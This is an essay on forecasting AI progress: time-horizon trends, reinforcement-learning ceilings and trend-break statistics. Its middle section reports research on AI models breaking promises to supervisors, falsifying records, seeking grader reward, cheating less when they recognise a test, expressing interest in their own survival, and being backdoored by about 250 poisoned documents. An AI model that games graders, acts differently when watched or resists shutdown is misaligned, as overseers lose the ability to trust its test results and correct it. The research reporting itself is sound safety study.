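METR's 50% time horizon is the length of task, measured in human working time, that a model completes half the time. METR originally estimated a doubling time of seven months, which is a factor of 3.3 a year. For models released since 2024, the doubling time is about four months, or a factor of 8 a year. Going from seven months to four would be a 75% speed-up, but estimates of the change depend on which models are included in each trend line. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* estimates a speed-up of only 40%, starting in October 2024.

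The faster trend surprised people who follow it closely. In January 2026, when the best model had a horizon of about five hours, Cotra's median forecast for the end of the year was 24 hours (*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, 2026). By early March, METR had estimated a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which came out two and a half months after the five-hour model.

Cotra did not take the 12-hour estimate literally, because its 95% confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. The lower end would mean almost no progress, and the upper end almost four doublings. The model completed so many of METR's tasks that few failures remained to show where its limit lay. METR also had few very long tasks and often had to guess how long they would take a person.

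Later analysts disagreed more about the individual horizons than about the trend. ErnestScribbler (2026) recalculated the horizons in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowing for errors in the human completion times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but a systematic error in the human times as large as the typical difference between people could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time could still change if METR gave harder tasks to more skilled people, because their times would understate how long those tasks take a typical expert and make recent horizons too short.

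A doubling of the time horizon can also represent different amounts of progress at different task lengths. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks taking people between about 2 and 30 minutes are almost equally difficult for AI. Extending the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Leading models passed through most of the easy range in 2023 and 2024. Adjusting for this makes their progress since then look faster by comparison, so the uneven difficulty does not explain the acceleration.

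METR added much longer and more open-ended tasks in its November 2026 update. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in the full title of *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". Forecasts therefore have the widest error bars for the newest models, which would be the first to show a slowdown.

### A ceiling on reinforcement learning

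Pretraining loss follows a power law over many orders of magnitude, but Devvrit Khatri and colleagues found a different shape for reinforcement learning in 2025. They used more than 400,000 GPU-hours to compare training methods, and fitted the share of unseen problems that a model solves, R, with an S-shaped curve:

R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

C is the compute spent on reinforcement learning, R₀ is the starting pass rate, and A is the pass rate's ceiling. C_mid is the compute at which the pass rate is halfway from R₀ to A, and B sets how steeply the curve rises.

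As an invented example, take a starting rate of 20%, a ceiling of 60% and B equal to 1.

| Compute relative to C_mid | Pass rate | Gain from the last tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 23.6% | |
| 1 | 40.0% | 16.4 points |
| 10 | 56.4% | 16.4 points |
| 100 | 59.6% | 3.2 points |

A developer who had seen only the first three rows might expect another 16 points from the next tenfold increase but would get only 3. Fitting the S-shaped curve helps avoid this mistake. Khatri and colleagues used the early part of a training run to predict its results up to 100,000 GPU-hours, and the predictions held up well.

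The ceiling is specific to the model, training method and set of problems. A pass rate cannot exceed 100%, and developers can move on to harder problems, so the curve does not show that ability itself saturates. Some changes in method only let a model approach the same ceiling with less compute, while others raise it. For example, computing the model's last layer in higher precision raised the ceiling from 52% to 61%. A larger base model also raised it, and outperformed the smaller one using a sixth of the reinforcement learning compute. The larger model's result suggests that reinforcement learning works best alongside better pretraining and only partly substitutes for it.

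Toby Ord argued that the returns to reinforcement learning are poor even well below any ceiling. He compared two charts of accuracy on a mathematics competition that OpenAI had published with o1. With 100 times as much reasoning per answer, accuracy rose from about 20% to 80%. With 100 times as much reinforcement learning, it rose from about 33% to 66%, roughly half the gain. Matching the effect of longer reasoning would therefore take about 100², or 10,000, times as much reinforcement learning. Ord also estimated that 1,000 times as much reasoning is worth about as much as 100 times the pretraining compute. By the same squaring, reinforcement learning would need about a million times the compute to produce that gain.

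His estimate relies on one competition and one early model, and Khatri's experiments show that better methods can change the returns. Poor returns also mattered less while reinforcement learning took only a small share of training compute.

The ECI frontier had not slowed by mid-2026, rising about 15 points a year from GPT-5.2 Pro in December 2025 to Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. However, it did not speed up to match the faster fall in OpenAI's pretraining loss, possibly because the contribution from reinforcement learning had begun to shrink just as pretraining recovered. METR tentatively attributes this to OpenAI's models varying in the balance between the strength of the base model and skill in using additional tokens. We cannot tell from published scores which explanation is right.

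### What longer reasoning costs

A developer pays for training once but for reasoning every time a model answers. Ord concluded from comparisons of models with and without long reasoning that most of the recent gains came from more inference compute. If so, progress would have to slow once answers became too expensive to be worth buying.

Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, replied that the cost of running models can rise for two reasons. A model may use more compute on the same task, or it may take on larger tasks, which would also cost more if a person did them. For example, one model might cost $5 to run on a task that would take a person an hour and cost $100, while its successor might cost $50 to run on a ten-hour task that would cost $1,000. The cost of running the model has risen tenfold but is still 5% of what a person would cost. Only a rise in that percentage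 would mean that the developer was getting better performance by spending more. Greenblatt argued that such a rise does not explain most recent progress.

The distinction weakens Ord's conclusion about how soon cost will stop progress, but it does not refute his comparisons on fixed exam questions, where the task stayed the same size. To settle the matter, we would need to compare models' success rates on the same tasks at the same cost. Neither ECI nor the time horizon provides this comparison, because both let models use varying numbers of tokens.

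### How far the chip parallel holds

Multicore chips still needed smaller transistors, since each new core had to fit on the chip and within its power budget. Reinforcement learning depends on pretraining in a similar way, because the base model determines which attempts succeed and the best performance that training can reach. A forecaster should therefore not assume that one would continue at full speed if the other stopped. Ivanov's figure of 52% is the best available estimate of how much progress would continue, but it comes from a period when base models were also improving.

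The parallel with multicore processors is weaker for the pace of progress. Extra cores made up for slower single-thread growth in only some programs, whereas the broadest index of AI ability rose about twice as fast after 2024 as before. AI users also benefited without having to rewrite anything.

Clock speeds have never returned to their old rate of growth since Dennard scaling broke down, but OpenAI's pretraining loss began to fall again in 2026. The plateau that made reinforcement learning look like a replacement for pretraining was probably a delay at one company rather than a lasting limit.

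## Whether safety-relevant behaviour follows scaling laws

Nobody has found a formula that predicts a future model's rate of cheating or deception from its training compute, as the 2020 and 2022 formulas predict its loss. Researchers have found several regular curves, but most describe how a single model's behaviour changes, for example as it is optimised further against one reward or receives more queries from users. As model size increased, behaviour improved, worsened, did one and then the other, or stayed the same, depending on what researchers measured.

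### Optimising an imperfect reward

Developers often train a language model against a reward model, a second network that predicts which of two answers people would prefer. The reward model is an imperfect proxy for human judgement, so too much training against it makes the language model produce answers that score well but are actually worse. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) measured how this effect grows.

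*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges, who would have cost too much. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and most of those labels were used to train smaller proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. A language model with 1.2 billion parameters was then optimised against each proxy, and the results were checked with the gold model.

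The simplest way to optimise is best-of-n sampling, in which the language model writes n answers and the developer keeps the one with the highest proxy score. The gold score then follows

gold score = d × (α − β × d)

where α and β are fitted constants and d measures how far the chosen answers have moved from what the model would normally write. (Formally, d is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two distributions. For best-of-n, d² = ln n − (n − 1)/n.) The table uses invented constants, α = 1 and β = 0.2.

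| Answers per question (n) | d | Gold score |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.18 | 0.90 |
| 100 | 1.90 | 1.18 |
| 1,000 | 2.43 | 1.25 |
| 60,000 | 3.16 | 1.16 |

In this example, real quality peaks at about 1,400 answers and then falls, while the proxy score keeps rising. A developer who watched only the proxy would see steady progress. For reinforcement learning, the fitted formula is d × (α − β × ln d), which also rises and then falls.

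Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, before they ran the experiment up to n = 60,000. The formula predicted the gold scores in the larger experiment well, but this was a short extrapolation in d, which grows only about 30% between those points.

The constants changed smoothly with the proxy's size, so the team could also predict the peak gold score for a proxy of a given size. The effect of the amount of preference data was less regular. Proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance, and no simple formula described the improvement beyond that number. Four years later, *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) still describes accurate scaling laws as an eventual goal.

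The rise and fall is better established than the exact formula. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports the same pattern for methods that train on preference data without a separate reward model. The reinforcement learning formula fitted those results well, but a simple quadratic in d fitted them about as well.

Also, no theory predicts where the peak should be. If the proxy were the true score plus independent noise with the same variance, then under simple assumptions each extra point of proxy score would add half a point of real quality, and quality would never fall. Since it did fall past the peak, noise of that kind cannot be the whole explanation.

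Gao and colleagues tried only two sizes of language model, 1.2 and 6 billion parameters, and the gold score peaked at nearly the same d for both. The larger model therefore did not over-optimise sooner, but two sizes are too few to establish a trend. Their formula is the closest thing safety research has to the loss law, but it requires a gold score. A developer who trains a model on real human preferences has no such score with which to tell when the peak has passed.

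### Forecasting rare behaviour from a small test

A model can pass a test of 1,000 queries and still do something dangerous once it answers millions. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) presents a way to estimate that risk from the smaller test. Each query has an elicitation probability, the chance that the model responds to it with the harmful output. The method extrapolates from the highest of these probabilities in the test to queries too rare to have appeared in it.

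The extrapolation resembles OpenAI's forecast of GPT-4's coding scores, with the number of queries in place of compute. Suppose one query in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least 0.1%, and one in 1,000 has at least 1%. The negative logarithm falls from 6.91 to 4.61, or by a third. If it falls by a third with every further factor of ten, the rarer queries look like this:

| How rare the query is | Negative logarithm | Elicitation probability |
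|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 6.91 | 0.1% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 4.61 | 1% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 3.07 | 4.6% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 2.05 | 13% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 1.36 | 26% |

A test of 1,000 queries covers only the top two rows, which look fairly harmless.

The researchers tested the method on harmful outputs about 19 dangerous substances, using test sets of 100 to 1,000 queries. They predicted how often queries in a larger deployment set would exceed thresholds between 10% and 90%, even when no query in the test set had done so. The forecasts worked well in all these settings. An alternative method, which assumed a log-normal distribution, badly underestimated the frequency of the worst queries. Both methods used the same test results, so their forecasts differed because they assumed different tail shapes.

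*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) takes a related approach, using a test set of queries to predict the risk in a larger deployment set. If one query in 10,000 crosses a harm threshold, the chance that at least one of 10,000 independent queries does so is 1 − 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or 63%. The paper rephrases 309 queries to make 7,725, then assigns 30% to the test set and 70% to the deployment set. Estimates from the test set reliably predicted the risk in the deployment set, but the deployment set was only a little more than twice as large.

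Both methods assume that users ask the same kinds of question as the testers did, but people trying to cause harm may not. Both curves also describe only one model, so a developer can use them to decide whether to release that model but has to repeat the measurements for the next one.

### Curves that turn around

Some behaviours get worse as models grow. Ian McKenzie and colleagues organised the Inverse Scaling Prize, a contest to find such cases, and reported 11 winning tasks in 2023 after testing models with up to 280 billion parameters. One task asks for a famous saying with a different last word. Larger models have learned the saying more thoroughly and are more likely to give the usual ending. Most of the tasks involve ordinary mistakes like this, but one is closer to a security problem. It asks the model to repeat text containing an instruction that the model should not follow.

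Jason Wei and colleagues then tested models with up to 540 billion parameters and about five times as much training compute as before. Accuracy kept falling on only four of the 11 tasks. On six it fell and then rose again, and on the last it rose. They attribute the U shape to a distracting easier task within each of the six. Small models can do neither task, medium-sized models do the easier one, and the largest do the intended one.

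Anyone who had extended the downward trends would have been wrong about seven of the 11 tasks after only a fivefold increase in compute. Nothing in the falling part of the curves indicated which tasks would recover. The same uncertainty applies to a safety score that has so far improved with size.

Longer reasoning can also make answers worse. In 2025 Aryo Gema and colleagues varied how long models reasoned about counting questions with irrelevant details, predictions from data with misleading features, logic puzzles and questions about AI risk. In one counting question, the model has to add up an apple and an orange, but is also told there is a 61% probability that they are particular varieties. Claude models became more distracted by such details as they reasoned for longer. OpenAI's o-series models were less affected by them but relied too much on how familiar a problem looked. On the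 questions about AI risk, Claude Sonnet 4 expressed more interest in its own survival when it reasoned for longer.

Gema and colleagues built most of these tasks to expose failures, and longer reasoning usually helps. Their results still show that the effect of longer reasoning can differ in direction between tasks and between model families, so a curve from one developer's models may not apply to another's.

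### A constant number of poisoned documents

An attacker who can place text on the web may be able to plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when a prompt contains a certain trigger. Larger models train on more text, so the attacker's share of it is smaller. In 2025, Alexandra Souly and colleagues tested whether this makes larger models safer, using models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, each trained on about 20 tokens per parameter. The backdoor they planted was harmless and made the models write gibberish after the trigger.

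The attack's success depended on the number of poisoned documents rather than their share of the training data. About 250 were enough at every model size, although the largest model trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. If the attack had required a fixed share, the largest model would have needed more than 5,000.

The flat trend is bad for defenders, because an attacker needs no more documents to poison a larger model, while the amount of text to inspect grows. The trend is easy to extrapolate, but it covers only a factor of about 20 in model size, ends well below frontier models, and concerns a very simple behaviour. More complicated backdoors could need more documents, and later training could weaken them.

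### Behaviour that depends on training

Two models of the same size can behave very differently because of what their developers rewarded. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) studied one such behaviour, reward-seeking, during the training of OpenAI's reasoning model o3. They define it as the degree to which a model's behaviour depends on what it believes is rewarded by its grader, the automated process that scores its outputs. Reward-seeking is hard to observe because a model that tries to please the grader behaves the same as one that tries to do what its developers want whenever the grader rewards what the developers want.

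To test whether a model was reward-seeking, researchers trained one copy on thousands of invented documents describing a grader that prefers one thing and company leaders who prefer the opposite. They trained another copy on documents with the preferences swapped. If both copies follow the grader's preference, the model is reward-seeking. They used invented documents because a capable model might recognise a preference stated in the prompt as part of a test.

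They applied this to four checkpoints (saved stages) of a capabilities-focused o3 training run that included no safety training. In one test, the model must promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, but can then finish its task only by using it. The table gives the share of attempts in which the model broke its promise.

| Stage of training | Documents say the grader rewards finishing the task | Documents say the grader rewards honesty | Ratio of the odds |
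|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 2 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 68 |

The pattern also appeared in a test about falsifying records. Across 14 programming tests whose documents concerned only harmless matters of coding style, the average preference for the grader grew during training. Preferences between other authorities, such as users and company leaders, changed much less. But the increase was clear on some tests and uncertain on others, including a standard set of programming exercises. Four checkpoints from one run can show the direction of the change, but they are too few to establish a formula for it.

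The result may not hold for other models. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) repeated the method on Olmo 3, an open model with published checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning on checkable problems, and found no such effect. o3's training may have been longer or more varied, which could explain the difference. Højmark and colleagues found that the size of the effect depends on the model. Training gpt-oss-120b to cheat on tests raised its average shift towards the grader from 33 to 86 percentage points, while similar training raised Kimi K2.5's only from 2 to 15.

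### Why traits spread

Several groups have begun to explain such changes with mathematics from evolutionary biology. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, introduces a framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) applies the Price equation, in which a trait spreads in proportion to its covariance with reproductive success, and substitutes reward for reproductive success.

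A trait can therefore spread even though nobody rewards it. If a model's more careful answers are also more flattering, rewarding care will increase flattery. In a small simulation, the researchers kept the reward function fixed and varied only a trait's initial frequency and its correlation with good answers. The trait rose or fell as the equation predicted. A trait that never appeared could not spread, whatever its correlation with reward.

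The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives a formula for the speed of the change. For a widely used reinforcement learning method, it is approximately

change in log-odds per batch = 2 × κη × g × π × (1 − π)

Here π is the share of attempts that show the behaviour, g is how much better those attempts score than the rest, and κη is a constant of the training recipe. The product π × (1 − π) is tiny when a behaviour is rare, so a rare behaviour spreads very slowly at first. If g stays constant, a behaviour that climbs from 1% of attempts to 90% spends about 78% of that time below 10%. Someone who checked the model halfway through and extrapolated the trend would conclude there was little to worry about.

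The formula also suggests forecasting from π and g, which a developer can measure before reinforcement learning starts. The Beam researchers estimated the recipe's constant from a single run and compared their predictions with the results of 318 runs. Together, π and g predicted the changes better than the behaviour's initial frequency alone.

Of all the regularities in safety, this one is most like Dennard's rule, because it follows from how the training algorithm works and its conditions are explicit. A forecast fails if g changes, for example because the developer fixes a flaw in the grader or the model gets better at exploiting it.

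The variety of training environments may affect reward-seeking more than compute does. *Physics of RL* uses a simplified mathematical model to argue that more varied training favours reward-seeking, since thinking about the grader helps in every environment while most specialised tricks help in only one. The rarer reward-seeking is at the start, the more variety is needed for it to become dominant, and the boundary is roughly a straight line on logarithmic axes. The line comes from simulations without any language models and relies on strong assumptions about how skills transfer. If the idea is right, a chart of reward-seeking against compute would mix up runs that differ in variety, the more important input.

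### Errors without a consistent direction

A model can also cause harm without pursuing anything in particular. Alexander Hägele and colleagues (2026) asked how much of a model's error is systematic and how much varies from one attempt to the next. They defined

incoherence = variance / (bias² + variance)

If the right answer is 100 and a model outputs 110 every time, all its error is bias and its incoherence is 0. A model that outputs 90 half the time and 110 the other half has the same squared error, but its incoherence is 1.

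In all the frontier models and tasks tested, failures became more incoherent as models spent longer reasoning and acting. Model size had no consistent effect, with larger models more incoherent than smaller ones in several experiments but less so in others.

A model can become more incoherent while making fewer errors. If a larger model cuts squared bias from 60 to 10 and variance from 40 to 20, its total error falls from 100 to 30 while its incoherence rises from 40% to 67%. Hägele and colleagues took their results as evidence that very capable models are relatively less likely to fail by consistently pursuing a wrong goal. That inference depends on extending a trend in reasoning length to longer tasks than anyone has tested. The reward-seeking in o3 also shows that reinforcement learning can make behaviour more consistent in an unwanted direction.

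### When models recognise a test

Tests of behaviour are more easily distorted than measurements of pretraining loss, because a model may act differently if it recognises that it is being tested. In *Measuring alignment eval tells*, a METR research note, Girit, Hariharan and Shor (2026) had AI agents investigate 19 alignment tests and 36 capability tests. Recent models were increasingly able to tell the two kinds apart, often because an environment looked fake or a task looked like a trap.

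This can bend a curve even if nothing changes in real use. Let u be the rate of misbehaviour when a model doesn't recognise a test, t the rate when it does, and r the share of tests it recognises. Then

measured rate = (1 − r) × u + r × t

Suppose four successive models all misbehave 20% of the time in real use and 2% of the time in tests they recognise.

| Model | Tests recognised | Measured misbehaviour | Misbehaviour in use |
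|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10% | 18.2% | 20% |
| B | 40% | 12.8% | 20% |
| C | 70% | 7.4% | 20% |
| D | 90% | 3.8% | 20% |

The measured rate falls by almost four-fifths, along a smooth curve that would be easy to extrapolate. The extrapolation would predict future test results well but would not predict behaviour in use.

Something like this may already have happened between two recent models. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) placed models in an environment designed to tempt them into cheating, with and without a statement that it belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour. The statement lowered Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate from 34% to 7%, but lowered that of its predecessor, Fable 5.1, only from 57% to 53%. On a wider set of such environments, Fable 5.2 cheated about 10% of the time, against about 30% for Claude Opus 5.5, the next best model. But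 Fable 5.2 also cheated on an ordinary programming task with a flawed scoring system, and peralice's impression was that outside the obvious traps it exploits graders about as often as Opus 5.5. The work took a few days, and peralice calls all of it very tentative.

Recognising a test doesn't always make a model look better. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared six models in OpenAI's safety tests with the same models in comparable real use. In both settings, the models met warnings, restrictions or obstacles during long tasks. All six did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was being evaluated made no significant difference. Telling it the test's purpose shifted the results substantially, in one direction when the stated purpose was correct and in the opposite direction when it was incorrect.

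These findings may be compatible, since peralice's statement also revealed that the benchmark measured behaviour, which is close to stating its purpose. Together they mean a planner doesn't know in advance whether a test result is too optimistic or too pessimistic.

In principle, a developer could correct for recognition by measuring r and t. Anthropic reports something close to r. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) says that Anthropic looked inside Claude Mythos 5.2 for signs that it was treating a situation as a test and that this affected a choice it made. Anthropic found these signs in 43% of audit transcripts, compared with 32–36% for three earlier models. But cheema points out that Anthropic gave little or no estimate of how much the behaviour changed, or in which direction.

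The correction also becomes more sensitive to chance variation in the measured rate as models get better at spotting tests. For model D in the table, the estimated rate in use is (3.8 − 0.9 × 2) / 0.1, or 20%. If chance raised the measured rate by one percentage point, to 4.8%, the estimate would rise to 30%.

Making tests more realistic helps to some extent. Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026), in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, placed four models in a simulated AI company to see whether they would sabotage safety research, and measured how well they could distinguish testing from real use. The UK's AI Security Institute improved its test environment until models could no longer reliably tell records of real use from real tasks rerun inside it. But when asked, the models could still recognise alignment tests by their tasks. A situation that tempts a model to do harm is unusual even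 in a realistic setting.

### Comparison with the loss law

No scaling relationship in safety is as well tested as the loss law, which kept its general form after several teams corrected its constants. Gao's formula has the best record among the safety relationships, including a prediction made in advance, but it comes mainly from one artificial set-up with small models. The forecasts of rare behaviour are probably the most useful in practice, and they apply to one model at a time. The equations for how traits spread have a clear mechanism, but they are only weeks old, and other researchers need to test them on frontier training runs.

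Of the chip industry's warning signs, the growth of a neglected term best fits safety-relevant behaviour. Telling Fable 5.1 about the benchmark changed its cheating rate by 4 percentage points, which a tester could reasonably have ignored. For Fable 5.2 the change was 27 points. Like leakage, the effect was small during the period when most tests were designed to ignore it. A plan that relies on falling rates of misbehaviour in tests also resembles the chip industry's roadmap in one respect, in that it needs tests that capable models cannot recognise, and nobody has yet shown how to make them.

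These signs don't imply that behaviour is about to get worse. Forecasters have a long, straight trend for loss and have to ask when it might bend. They have no established trend for most safety-relevant behaviour, so a break could go unnoticed, and an apparent improvement could be an artefact of the test.

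## How forecasters can allow for a break

Technology trends sometimes break, but extrapolating them has worked fairly well on average. Farmer and Lafond (2015) tested this in *How predictable is technological progress?* by forecasting the costs of 53 technologies from past dates, using only the data available at each date, and comparing the forecasts with the actual costs.

### A random walk with drift

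Their model describes the natural logarithm of a technology's cost:

log cost this year = log cost last year + μ + shock

The drift, μ, is the average yearly change, and the shocks are random with a standard deviation of K. The usual alternative is to fit a straight line through all the data and treat any departure from it as temporary. Suppose log cost normally falls by 0.10 a year but fell by 0.30 last year. The straight line predicts a rise of 0.10 next year, which would return the cost to its old path. The random walk predicts another fall of 0.10 from the new level, which keeps the unexpected gain without repeating it.

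Forecasts get worse with distance for two reasons. Shocks accumulate, and a forecaster who has only *m* past yearly changes to learn from will also get the drift slightly wrong. For a forecast τ years ahead,

expected squared error = K² × (m − 1)/(m − 3) × (τ + τ²/m)

The τ in the last bracket comes from accumulated shocks, and the τ²/m comes from error in estimating the drift. The fraction before the bracket corrects for estimating K from few data points. The table gives the square root of this formula, which is the typical error, as a multiple of K.

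| Years ahead | 5 past changes | 30 past changes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 | 1.1 |
| 5 | 4.5 | 2.5 |
| 10 | 7.7 | 3.8 |
| 20 | 14.1 | 6.0 |

Farmer and Lafond made 6,391 forecasts up to 20 years ahead, each based on five past changes. The errors grew with the length of the forecast about as the formula predicts, but the squared errors were roughly twice as large as predicted. Farmer and Lafond could explain the excess by letting part of each year's shock carry over into the next.

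In their data, the cost of a transistor fell by about 39% a year, and K was 0.24. With the correction above, a forecaster with 30 years of such data would predict a 150-fold fall over the next ten years, with a typical range of about 45-fold to 500-fold.

Several of the 53 cost records contain breaks. The model ignores them, but the measured errors include their effects, and Farmer and Lafond concluded that breaks were not large or common enough to make forecasting useless. This is encouraging, but about three-quarters of the technologies are chemicals and only four are computer hardware. The researchers also dropped 13 of their original 66 technologies, including nuclear power, because their costs had not fallen significantly over the whole record. A forecaster at the start of those records could not have known which to drop, so the test probably makes trends look somewhat more dependable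 than they are.

### Forecasting from production instead of time

A forecaster can also relate cost to an input, as in Wright's law, where cost falls as a power of the total number of units ever produced. In 2013, Béla Nagy and colleagues compared this with a generalised Moore's law, a simple trend over time, using nearly the same data as Farmer and Lafond. According to *Technological Parasitism* (2019), Wright's law forecast best and Moore's law was not far behind. Farmer and Lafond describe the two as roughly tied and criticise the comparison for treating departures from the trend as temporary, which made its short-term forecasts less accurate. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) also found only a slight advantage for Wright's law. When one method made a large error, the other usually erred in the same direction by a similar amount.

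We would expect this near-tie if production grows steadily. Suppose cost is proportional to production^(−w) and production grows as e^(g × t). Cost then falls as e^(−w × g × t), an ordinary exponential trend. The two methods give different forecasts only when the growth of production changes. Past data therefore provide little evidence of how much a law helps when growth in compute slows down, which is the case that matters most for AI.

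### A power law with a break in it

Wright's law and the neural scaling laws of 2020 and 2022 assume that the relationship between input and output keeps the same shape. Caballero, Gupta and colleagues (2022), in *Broken Neural Scaling Laws*, proposed a formula that can bend. With one break it reads

y = a + b × x^(−c₀) × [1 + (x/d)^(1/f)]^(−c₁ × f)

Here y is the measure of performance, such as loss, and x is the input, such as compute. The constant a is the limit that y approaches with unlimited input, b sets the height of the curve, and c₀ is the exponent before the break. The break happens around x = d and changes the exponent by c₁. A positive c₁ speeds up progress, a negative one slows it, and a large enough negative value makes performance get worse. The constant f sets how gradual the break is. A formula with several breaks has one bracket for each.

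The table illustrates why f matters by showing how far the loss is above what the original power law predicts. It uses invented numbers, with the exponent falling from 0.10 to 0.02 at the break and the limit a set to zero.

| Input relative to the break | Sharp break (f = 0.2) | Gradual break (f = 2) |
|---|---|---|
| One hundredth | under 0.001% | 1.5% |
| One tenth | under 0.001% | 4.5% |
| At the break | 1.1% | 12% |
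| 10 times | 20% | 26% |
| 100 times | 45% | 47% |

If the break is sharp, a developer whose largest training run is a tenth of the way to it cannot detect it, because the break's effect at that scale, 0.001%, is far smaller than ordinary variation between runs. A gradual break affects results much earlier. But a slightly smaller exponent with no break would fit those early results almost as well, so the developer would need very precise measurements to tell which is correct.

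Caballero and colleagues tested whether the formula could predict results from larger runs than those it was fitted to. It beat four simpler formulas on 69% of image-classification tasks and 75% of language tasks, while the best competitor won on 14% and 10%. Most of the curves they plotted cover the region around a single break, so the results are good evidence that the formula can extend a curve that has started to bend, but not that it can find a sharp break beyond the data.

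The formula is also very flexible, because each break adds three constants. Caballero and colleagues note that with enough breaks it can fit any smooth curve. A close fit to existing data is therefore weak evidence for the formula, and a forecaster should judge it only by how well it predicts data not used in the fit.

### Testing a change of slope

Fitting a line with two slopes to a chart of progress over time carries a similar risk. Such a line has four constants: a starting level, two slopes and the date when the slope changes. It can never fit worse than a single straight line, because the two slopes could be equal. OpenAI published the loss of only 13 models, which is few for fitting four constants.

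Searching for the date where a break fits best makes false alarms more likely. If a forecaster ran ten independent tests, one per date, each with a 5% chance of showing a break by luck, the chance of at least one false alarm would be 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. Neighbouring dates share most of their data, so the real chance is lower, though still above 5%. It is higher if progress resembles a random walk, in which a few lucky years in a row look like a new slope.

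The choice of models matters too. *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026) redraws METR's chart of Anthropic's capability scores using only public models, then only the largest models, and then only those called Opus. dprkay expected a jump when Anthropic's larger Mythos models arrived and a moderate acceleration after it, and found that a jump followed by a slope 1.63 times as steep fitted quite well. Some of the internal models on the chart share dates with public ones. dprkay takes them to be versions of the same pretrained model, in which case they add little independent evidence.

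A jump and a new slope can look alike for a while and then lead to very different forecasts. Suppose a score has been rising by 10 points a year, and a year later it is 10 points above that trend. After another year, it will still be 10 points above the old trend if it jumped once, but 20 points above if its slope doubled.

A forecaster who suspects a break can check it in three steps:

1. Fit a single line, a line with a jump and a line with two slopes to the data up to some past date. See which best predicts the later data, then move the date forward and repeat. Epoch AI did this for its study of whether AI progress had accelerated, and mainly compared predictions over the next six months.
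2. Leave out individual models, or a tenth of the record at a time, and fit everything again. If the best curve or the date of the break changes, the break depends on a few points.
3. Simulate many series that have no break but the same dates, average slope and size of shocks as the real one, and fit two slopes to each. If a fifth of them show a break as large as the real one, the break could easily be chance. Farmer and Lafond used simulated data in the same way to test their own model.

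OpenAI's loss data don't yet cover enough time for the six-month version of the prediction test. Cotra and Denain put the break in February 2026, and the latest model came out nine months later. A forecaster who held back six months of data for checking would have only three months from which to estimate the new slope.

### From a loss of 0.76 to 0.70

The two slopes can still show how to forecast with an uncertain break. From GPT-6.2 Astra's 0.76 in November 2026, log-perplexity has to fall by 0.06 to reach 0.70, the top of Pachocki's range for further transformative capabilities. The time needed is

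- at the slow slope, 0.06 / 0.022 = 2.7 years, or August 2029
- at the fast slope, 0.06 / 0.156 = 0.38 years, or April 2027

The table shows how the average date changes with the probability a forecaster gives to the fast slope, assuming that one of the two slopes holds.

| Probability of the fast slope | Average date | Most likely date |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | February 2029 | August 2029 |
| 50% | June 2028 | neither |
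| 80% | September 2027 | April 2027 |

If each slope has a 50% chance, the average date is June 2028, but neither slope gives that date. A company that planned for it would be 14 months late or 14 months early. The result also depends on whether the forecaster averages the dates or the slopes. The average slope, 0.089 a year, reaches 0.70 in July 2027, eleven months earlier. It is better to report a 50% chance by the middle of 2027 and most of the remaining probability in 2029.

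Each slope is also uncertain. Techkoll reports that METR puts the acceleration at four to ten times. If the slow slope is right, the fast date would fall three to eight months after November 2026.

The forecaster also has to say whether an unreleased model counts as reaching 0.70. OpenAI already has an unreleased model at 0.732, almost halfway there. Starting from that model, OpenAI would reach 0.70 internally in about May 2028 at the slow slope and about February 2027 at the fast slope. At the slow slope, it would not release a model at 0.732 until early 2028, so its next few releases will probably make progress look faster than that slope even if progress in the laboratory has already slowed.

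### Rules for a hedged forecast

Forecasters should predict a scaling law's inputs separately from the law itself. Patel and Han's experiments, for example, imply that training efficiency rose about 1.51-fold a year from better data and 1.24-fold from better model recipes. The table combines these rates with the 2024 refit of the loss formula, in which halving the avoidable loss takes 49 times the effective compute.

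| Assumption | Yearly growth in effective compute | Years to halve the avoidable loss |
|---|---|---|
| Compute grows 3.55-fold a year and both improvements continue | 6.7 times | 2.0 |
| Data stop improving | 4.4 times | 2.6 |
| Compute grows only 1.4-fold a year | 2.6 times | 4.0 |
| Data stop improving and compute grows only 1.4-fold a year | 1.7 times | 7.0 |

Every row uses the same scaling law. The efficiency figures come from small models, so the years are approximate. But the calculation gives forecasters a reason to watch spending on compute more closely than the supply of better data, which a trend line through release dates could not have shown.

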